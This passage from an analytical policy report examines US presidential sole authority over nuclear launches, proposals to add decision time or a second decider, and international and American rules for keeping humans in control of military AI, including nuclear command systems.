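Defenders of sole authority argue that a nuclear decision may have to be made very quickly. They are right that consultation would take up scarce time if the president had to decide on retaliation before impact. On Blair's timeline, a second official who needed two minutes to listen and answer would use more than a quarter of the president's seven minutes. Reversion would limit the delay, and a president willing to retaliate with submarines would not face that deadline. The need for speed is seldom a good argument for sole authority over first use. Singh, who opposes giving Congress a role, accepts that the main problem there is who has legitimate authority and how deadlock would look to an enemy, rather than timing. The hardest case is a strike to stop an attack that intelligence agencies believe is about to begin.

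They also argue that a threat deters only if the enemy believes a leader can carry it out. An additional veto might lead an enemy to hope that somebody will refuse. This worry seems small for retaliation, because few officials would withhold consent after nuclear weapons had destroyed American cities.

The worry is justified for first use, because restrictions would make some threats less believable. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. Singh points out that under the Markey–Lieu bill, no president could make that threat credibly unless Congress had openly authorised it in advance. The government had privately ruled out using nuclear weapons, so the bill would have made a bluff harder. Whether that is a loss depends on how often such threats prevent wars and how often they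 make them worse. Historians disagree about whether Baker's warning had any effect. Requiring the concurrence of two officials would weaken threats less, because they could give it in private.

A third argument against sharing launch authority is that only one mind can lead decisively in such a crisis. Wellerstein compares this to Plato's claim that a ship needs a single captain, and notes that Plato thought the claim justified dictatorship. He wants the debate to draw on research about groups instead. Small groups may fall into groupthink, while members of large groups may each leave the responsibility to someone else.

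For retaliation, the practical danger is that crews might receive conflicting orders. To prevent this, each official could hold part of the launch code, as reportedly happens in France, so that crews receive either one complete order or none. For first use, a disagreement would usually prevent a launch, which is safe if no attack is coming. The risk of confusion is greater in cases between the two. Knight-Boyle asks how officers would tell first use from a response to an imminent attack, and warns that arguing about the distinction could delay an urgent order.

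The last argument is civilian control, which was Truman's reason for keeping the decision to himself. It favours having civilians decide on both first use and retaliation, but not necessarily having one civilian decide alone. Today's informal check comes from the military. In early 2021, General Milley advised officers in the command system to call him if President Trump ordered a nuclear strike. Betts and Waxman call it "unreliable" to depend on military disobedience without clear legal backing. Wellerstein asks people who trust the generals to refuse a bad order why they would not make that veto formal. He argues that if having a veto is less frightening than having none, the debate should turn to who should hold it.

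Knight-Boyle replies that giving an appointed official a veto over an elected president is also a problem for democracy. That objection is weaker for the vice president and the Speaker, who both hold elected office.

Lawyers disagree about whether Congress could impose any of these rules. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could both make rules for the armed forces and direct their operations. The Constitution that replaced the Articles kept only the first power, which Singh takes as a sign that only the president directs operations. Wellerstein considers the Constitution weak support for sole authority, since it divides war powers between Congress and the president and was written long before nuclear weapons. A president could avoid the dispute by creating a consent rule through an executive order, but that president or any successor could also cancel it.

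Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the risk. Sole authority is easier to defend for a launch under attack than for first use. When a country is considering first use, there is usually time to find a second person, and if the two don't agree, the country is no worse off than before.

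### More minutes

Governments can also reduce the need for a single decider by allowing more time for the decision. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the analyst Tom Collina want the United States to end the option to launch on warning and take its land-based missiles off alert. They argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response, and that a president should have as much time as possible to avoid blundering into nuclear war.

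On Blair's timeline, their plan would let the president wait at least until the warheads landed, between minutes 27 and 30, instead of deciding by minute 17. This would add 10 to 13 minutes, whereas software that assessed the warning instantly would add at most three. Consultation could last 17 to 20 minutes instead of seven, long enough to consult all eleven advisers two or three times instead of once. In a submarine attack from close range, the plan would add about eight minutes, though the president might not survive the first explosions.

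| Change | Time gained before the first warheads land | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Instant AI assessment | Up to 3 minutes | The decision may come before radar confirmation |
| No launch under attack | 10–13 minutes | The country may lose its silo-based missiles |
| Land-based missiles off alert | 10–13 minutes | Missiles may fail to restart, and rivals may race to restart theirs |
| More submarines and bombers ready | None directly, but waiting costs less | An enemy may see preparations for an attack |
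| Hotline | None directly, but leaders can exchange information | An attacker can lie |

The larger gain in time would also bring better evidence. Ground-based radars would have at least 17 minutes to confirm or contradict the satellite warning, and if no warheads landed, everybody would know the alarm was false. A second official would also be easier to reach in 20 minutes than in seven.

A president could stop relying on launch under attack without buying any equipment, but officers would have to rehearse waiting as seriously as they now rehearse launching. If this were only a policy, a frightened president could still launch under attack. Taking the land-based missiles off alert would physically remove that option, but it would not prevent a rash first strike, since submarines could still fire about 15 minutes after an order.

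Weaver told Knight-Boyle that taking the current missiles off alert would cause technical trouble. Their guidance systems were designed to run continuously, and when crews turn them off for maintenance, they often fail to restart properly. Engineers could design a replacement missile without this problem, but Weaver's other objection would remain. If Russia and the United States both took their missiles off alert, each might rush to put its own back on alert in a crisis, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike.

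That temptation would be weaker if the other side had other weapons it could retaliate with. A country whose missiles were ready six hours before its opponent's could destroy the unready missiles in their silos, but the opponent could still strike back from its submarines. Taking missiles off alert is therefore safest for countries whose other weapons can survive an attack.

Weaver would rather make more weapons survivable when a crisis begins, by sending additional submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert. In an invented example, a country with 400 warheads in silos and 400 at sea would lose half its force if the silos were destroyed. If it doubled the number at sea and added 300 on alert bombers, it would lose only about 27 percent, so it would be under less pressure to launch. But Knight-Boyle warns that an enemy could interpret these steps as preparation for an attack, and that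 keeping more weapons on alert could raise the risk of an accident. Blair proposed a more permanent solution: phasing out land-based missiles and keeping only forces that don't have to be launched quickly.

Peter Feaver has argued for missile defences that could stop an attack and so let the president decide afterwards whether to retaliate. The president could rely on such a system only if it worked against hundreds of warheads. Russia and China could respond by building more missiles, and both have already cited American defences as a reason for developing new weapons.

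A hotline can help leaders find out what is happening, although it does not delay a missile. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A denial over the hotline would be weak evidence of a false alarm, because most attackers would also deny attacking. If an innocent government always denied it and an attacker did so 90 percent of the time, a denial would raise the odds that the alarm was false by a factor of only about 1.1. A hotline is more useful for passing on facts that the other side can check, such as the planned path of a research rocket. It can also help before anyone launches. During the tense weeks around the end of Trump's first term, Milley called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning to attack.

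Changes that Russia and the United States both make would help most, because each would then have less reason to fear a sudden attack. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Releases New Legal Analysis*, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn want both countries to change their forces and policies so that leaders have more than minutes to decide. They present this as a complement to better consultation and a stronger role for Congress.

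### Bills and public opinion

Congress has never passed a limit on who may order first use. In 1972, the Senate voted 68 to 10 against an amendment by William Fulbright that would have required congressional approval. Markey and Lieu's bill won 81 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate in the 2017–19 Congress, according to Singh, but neither chamber voted on it. Markey and Lieu reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate version went to the Foreign Relations Committee, and wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) lists no recorded vote. Markey (2025) also drafted it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

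The war with Iran has made the issue more urgent. In May 2026, Slovic and McDermott urged lawmakers and officials to act before the president considered using nuclear weapons there (*Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, 2026). In October, more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026). The organisers were responding to what Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) describes as several threats by Trump to use nuclear weapons after the midterm elections.

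A vote in Congress may achieve little, as the same war shows. In June, the House voted 215–208 and the Senate 50–48 to order American troops out. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) explains that the resolution did not have the force of law, and the fighting continued. *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) accuses Trump of defying Congress and calls for firmer action.

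After the November elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers, according to CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war*. That makes a vote on first use more likely, but a president can veto a bill limiting presidential power, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. With June's attendance, that would be 282 votes in the House and 66 in the Senate.

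Many Americans dislike sole authority, though their views seem to depend on who is president. El Baz's *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* reports that 61 percent were uncomfortable with it in 2023, when Joe Biden was in office, including 73 percent of Republicans and 48 percent of Democrats. In February 2026, AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* reported that 92 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans had little or no trust in Trump to make the right decisions on nuclear weapons. The two polls asked different questions, but in both, concern was much higher among members of the party that did not hold the presidency.

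People who are uncomfortable with sole authority do not always want a second decider. In a UMass Amherst survey of 1,500 Americans, 56 percent of the general public wanted much stricter conditions for a nuclear launch, but only about a third of those, or roughly 19 percent of the public, said they wanted another authority besides the president. Opinion can also change during a crisis. Support for sole authority fell by ten percentage points among veterans and serving troops during a bombing campaign, according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority*.

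Public opposition to nuclear use may also be less firm than it looks. In the UMass Amherst survey, 83 percent said that a nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. But when the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save many American soldiers, a majority of their respondents supported bombing an Iranian city and killing 100,000 civilians. Singh concludes from such results that fear of voters might not stop a president from ordering a first strike.

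## Rules for human control of military AI

The United States and several other countries have promised that people will control any decision to launch nuclear weapons, though an American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Other rules limit autonomy in conventional weapons. Most of these rules are policies or political statements, which a government can change on its own.

### The nuclear pledges

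In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a government strategy document, the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, told ChinaTalk that Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later that year. Their versions promise "human control and involvement" and also cover the actions that inform a decision. Under all three pledges, a program should not assess a missile warning and report it straight to the leader, even if the leader then decides what to do.

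China and the United States made a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Software could detect an attack, assess it and draft the response without any human check, and both governments would still be keeping their word as long as a person made the decision. Vaddi would not call the statement an agreement, only a sign of shared intent. Neither country can easily check the other's compliance, because both keep their military use of AI secret.

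Chris McGuire, who says he suggested an American pledge while working at the White House in 2021, did not intend it to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. He thinks AI will greatly improve early warning, and that only the launch decision must stay with the president. But he expects that once nuclear weapons have been used, AI might make many decisions, potentially including decisions on further nuclear strikes.

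The American pledge is less clear about what happens between the start and the end of nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president approving a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack individual launchers. The president would not have approved each strike individually. American nuclear forces have no such weapons now.

In the 2025 defense act, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. This wording protects the role of the officers who send the order and the crews who turn the keys, but not the role of the analysts who assess warnings of an attack.

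### Russia and the General Assembly

Russia has made no comparable public pledge. At a September 2026 meeting on conventional weapons, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that human control was important for obeying the laws of war, but that each state should choose the form of that control. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

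In resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, which is not legally binding, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. In the preamble, it expressed concern that AI could shorten the time for a response, but it set no minimum time.

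The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to United Nations press coverage. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opposed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the committee vote on 6 November as 115 to 8. No nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), so China must have abstained.

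The American, British and French votes are consistent with those countries' pledges of human control, because the resolution goes further. It covers whole command systems and calls on governments to explain how they will keep people in control. Still, the three governments declined to support a request to explain how they would keep their promise. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

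### American policy on weapons and decision support

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how many people or minutes that requires. Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive therefore divides authority over whether a weapon enters service among several officials, but one person may still order each attack.

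The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI more broadly, including decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though it does not bind them. Under the declaration, states should test military AI rigorously, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and train the people who use or approve it to understand its limits and resist automation bias. A February 2023 version also included a provision for human control of nuclear decisions, but the final text, published that November, omits it.

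The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for the update of Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its policy.

The memorandum gives some clues about the update. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor the system and take corrective action. A weapon could meet that definition if a person watched it and intervened after a mistake. The memorandum does not require anyone to approve an attack beforehand, though the directive might still do so.

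It also cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its accompanying guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The cancellation removed the version of the rule that applied directly to agencies adopting AI, but it did not repeal the policy statement in the 2025 defense act or, by its own terms, withdraw the 2022 pledge. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, an American privacy group, accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

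### The Geneva talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, the members assigned a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. The members will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding.

According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Because the conference decides by consensus, a few states can block a proposal that a large majority supports. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step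 forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

The experts will start from a set of rules that they adopted on 4 September after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It called for states to put each weapon under a responsible chain of command, make sure that people could deactivate it in time, limit its targets, where and for how long it operates and how many attacks it makes by itself, and take measures against automation bias. It did not specify how many people should exercise control, how much time they should have or where their information should come from.

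The text changed before the experts adopted it. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The chair said that the final version still required control and human judgment. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey held that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

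The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two firmer limits in August. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These limits would leave fewer judgments to software, because a warship remains a military object even if the information about it is an hour old. A civilian bus, by contrast, can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

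### A 30-second approval

Suppose software combines satellite data, reports a missile attack with 90 percent confidence and recommends a nuclear strike from the president's list of options. Duty officers see the same confidence score and pass it on. The president, on a call with only one commander, approves the recommendation after 30 seconds. Officers send the order and crews launch the missiles.

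| Instrument | Does the approval satisfy it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American pledge, 2022 | Probably | People pass on the warning, make the decision and carry it out |
| British and French pledges, applied to their own leaders | Probably | The same, if passing on a score counts as control |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Yes | A person makes the decision |
| 2025 defense act | Yes | People send the order and fire |
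| UN resolution 80/23 | Unclear | It does not define control or oversight |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | It governs weapons, not advice to a leader |
| Political Declaration | Depends on preparation | The user needs training and the software needs testing |
| June 2026 memorandum | Probably | Officers can monitor the software, and the order follows the chain of command |
| Geneva draft | Not covered | A person intervenes before the attack |

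If the software in the example instead reported directly to the president and no officer saw the warning first, that would break the 2022 pledges but not the US–China statement. If nobody had trained the president to use the software, the approval would fall short of the Political Declaration. But if the president spent ten minutes with several advisers and a separate radar report, hardly any answer in the table would change, even though the decision would be much safer.

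The nuclear rules would not apply in a conventional war, so a 30-second approval of an airstrike would face even fewer specific restrictions. The most important limits would come from the laws of war, which require attackers to take feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, so a hurried approval may be lawful when a missile is about to land but unlawful when the commander could have waited an hour for a new satellite image.

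A stricter test of human control is whether the people involved would have stopped a wrong recommendation. Testers could check this by planting false recommendations in exercises without telling participants which ones were false. If officers stopped all 20 of 20 planted errors, the testers could be 95 percent confident that officers would stop at least 86 percent of similar errors. The result would not cover kinds of error the testers hadn't thought of. Testers would also have to include correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

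### Reviews before and after adoption

Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI's assessments, or if AI had shortened the time to decide so much that people needed it to keep up. She wants every nuclear state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how its nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

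Earlier reviews could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. Williams thinks both assumptions may fail for AI. Reviewers would also need an unusual mix of knowledge, since people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers do not understand the models.

Other countries could learn that a classified review had taken place, who led it and whether the legislature received the results, even though they could not read the review itself. Lawmakers with security clearance could check how many recommendations the government had carried out. The reviewers' independence would be harder to establish, because people with the clearance and experience to do the work often come from the organisations under review.

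Reviews can also be too infrequent. If reviewers examined a system every five years and its developers updated it every three months, the reviewers would see only one version in 20. A government could instead require a new review after any change that affected how the software assessed warnings or ranked options.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would add an assessment before AI entered nuclear command. Several defense and nuclear agencies would write common standards, and testers would measure how often a system invented information under realistic conditions. They would also test it with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate cyberattacks on the software and the people using it. Most of the experiments on time pressure used students or civilians, so tests with actual operators would provide important missing evidence.

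The proposal would give Strategic Command a leading role in applying the standards, because it knows how the systems work in practice. But Strategic Command also wants to use the software, so it might be tempted to accept weak test results. Officials could reduce that temptation by fixing the passing score before the test and giving a separate agency the power to block adoption.

Supporters of faster adoption object to the delay. The June memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's use of AI. The objection has some merit if the new software would detect real attacks better than the old system, because a year of testing would then mean another year of worse warnings. During the test, the government could run the new software alongside the old without letting it influence alerts. This would provide evidence from daily operations but would not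 improve warnings in the meantime.

### Limits on what AI may do

A government could also ban AI from certain functions. McGuire favours a clear ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, partly because they would add little military advantage, but he considers a ban on all autonomous weapons militarily unrealistic. For missile warning, a narrower rule could let AI flag a launch but allow only a human analyst to raise the official level of confidence that an attack is under way.

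Rivals would struggle to verify limits that exist only in software, because a country could let inspectors examine its code and then install a different version after they left. A hardware limit would be easier to check. If launch codes could leave a command center only through a hand-operated device with no link to other computers, inspectors could examine the device and its wiring. But they still could not tell whether the operators were simply following an AI's instructions.

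The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into practical safeguards. Governments reveal little about nuclear command, so early agreements would probably have to rely on exchanges of information. Two governments might tell each other, for example, which functions they had closed to AI and how often they conducted fail-safe reviews. Neither could be sure the other was telling the truth, but a detailed false statement would be riskier than a vague one because a defector or a leaked document could expose it.

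### Separate information and recorded objections

Of the several proposals to make the people in the loop more useful, training is the most widely accepted. The Political Declaration and the Geneva draft both include it, and the June memorandum ordered a new AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days. Checking whether staff catch planted errors would be a better test of the training than attendance records, which would show only that people had taken a course.

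Independent channels would let at least one officer assess a warning from data that the AI had not processed. An auditor could verify this by tracing each display back to its sensors and by switching off the AI during an exercise. If the officer could then no longer assess the warning, the channel was not independent. A second channel would cost money, could give hackers another target and might disagree with the first when there is no time to resolve the difference. Even then, the president would learn from the disagreement that the evidence was weaker than the AI's score suggested.

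A command system could also record each officer's assessment before anyone else sees it, along with any objections and how the leader responded. Inspectors could then compare the times to see whether officers had made their own judgments or copied the machine's. Officers could learn from records of exercises, false alarms and conventional strikes, though a log would be of little use after a nuclear war. If the log showed that one analyst had repeatedly noticed real errors and nobody had responded, commanders could fix the problem before the next crisis.

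Recording dissent might also distort it. Officers who feared blame could object to everything to protect themselves, or stay silent because their superiors would read the log. An inspector outside the chain of command could keep the names confidential and report only the patterns. The log would still not give dissenters any authority, because a leader could read an objection and proceed anyway.

### Minimum review times

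A minimum review time would prevent 30-second approvals. The software could block approval until a set period had passed, and its time records would let inspectors check compliance. Officials could wait out the period without reviewing anything, so the rule would work better if they also had to record what evidence they had checked.

Such a rule could limit the pace of a whole campaign. If each target required at least 30 minutes of review, for example, 20 reviewers working 12-hour days could approve no more than 480 targets a day. If a force with those 20 reviewers attacked 1,000 new targets a day, legislators could tell that it was breaking the rule without seeing any classified targets.

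The strongest objection to a minimum delay before firing is that it can get people killed. A missile flying at 700 metres per second from 28 kilometres away reaches a ship in 40 seconds, so a crew that had to wait one minute could not shoot it down. Defensive weapons therefore need an exemption, or rules that people approve in advance.

For attacks on other targets, delay can save lives or lead to more deaths. Suppose five of 100 recommended strikes are mistaken, and ten more minutes of review lets officers stop three of them instead of two. The additional strike they stop would have killed ten civilians, but the delay lets two enemy missile launchers escape. If each launcher goes on to kill three people, the delay saves four lives overall, but if each kills eight, it leads to six more deaths. Commanders would rarely know these numbers in advance, but they could set longer minimum review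 times for buildings, which can't move, than for launchers about to fire.

In nuclear decisions, the right minimum time depends on whether an attack is under way. When a president is considering first use without an imminent threat, a minimum of several hours would usually do little harm. During a launch under attack, a two-minute minimum would fit within the seven minutes in Blair's timeline, but it might not fit if a submarine launched the missiles from close range.

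A president would also need a way to override the minimum in an unforeseen emergency. If the president could do this alone, the minimum would be little more than advice. If a second official had to agree, the rule would become a two-person rule for hurried decisions, which the president could avoid by waiting.
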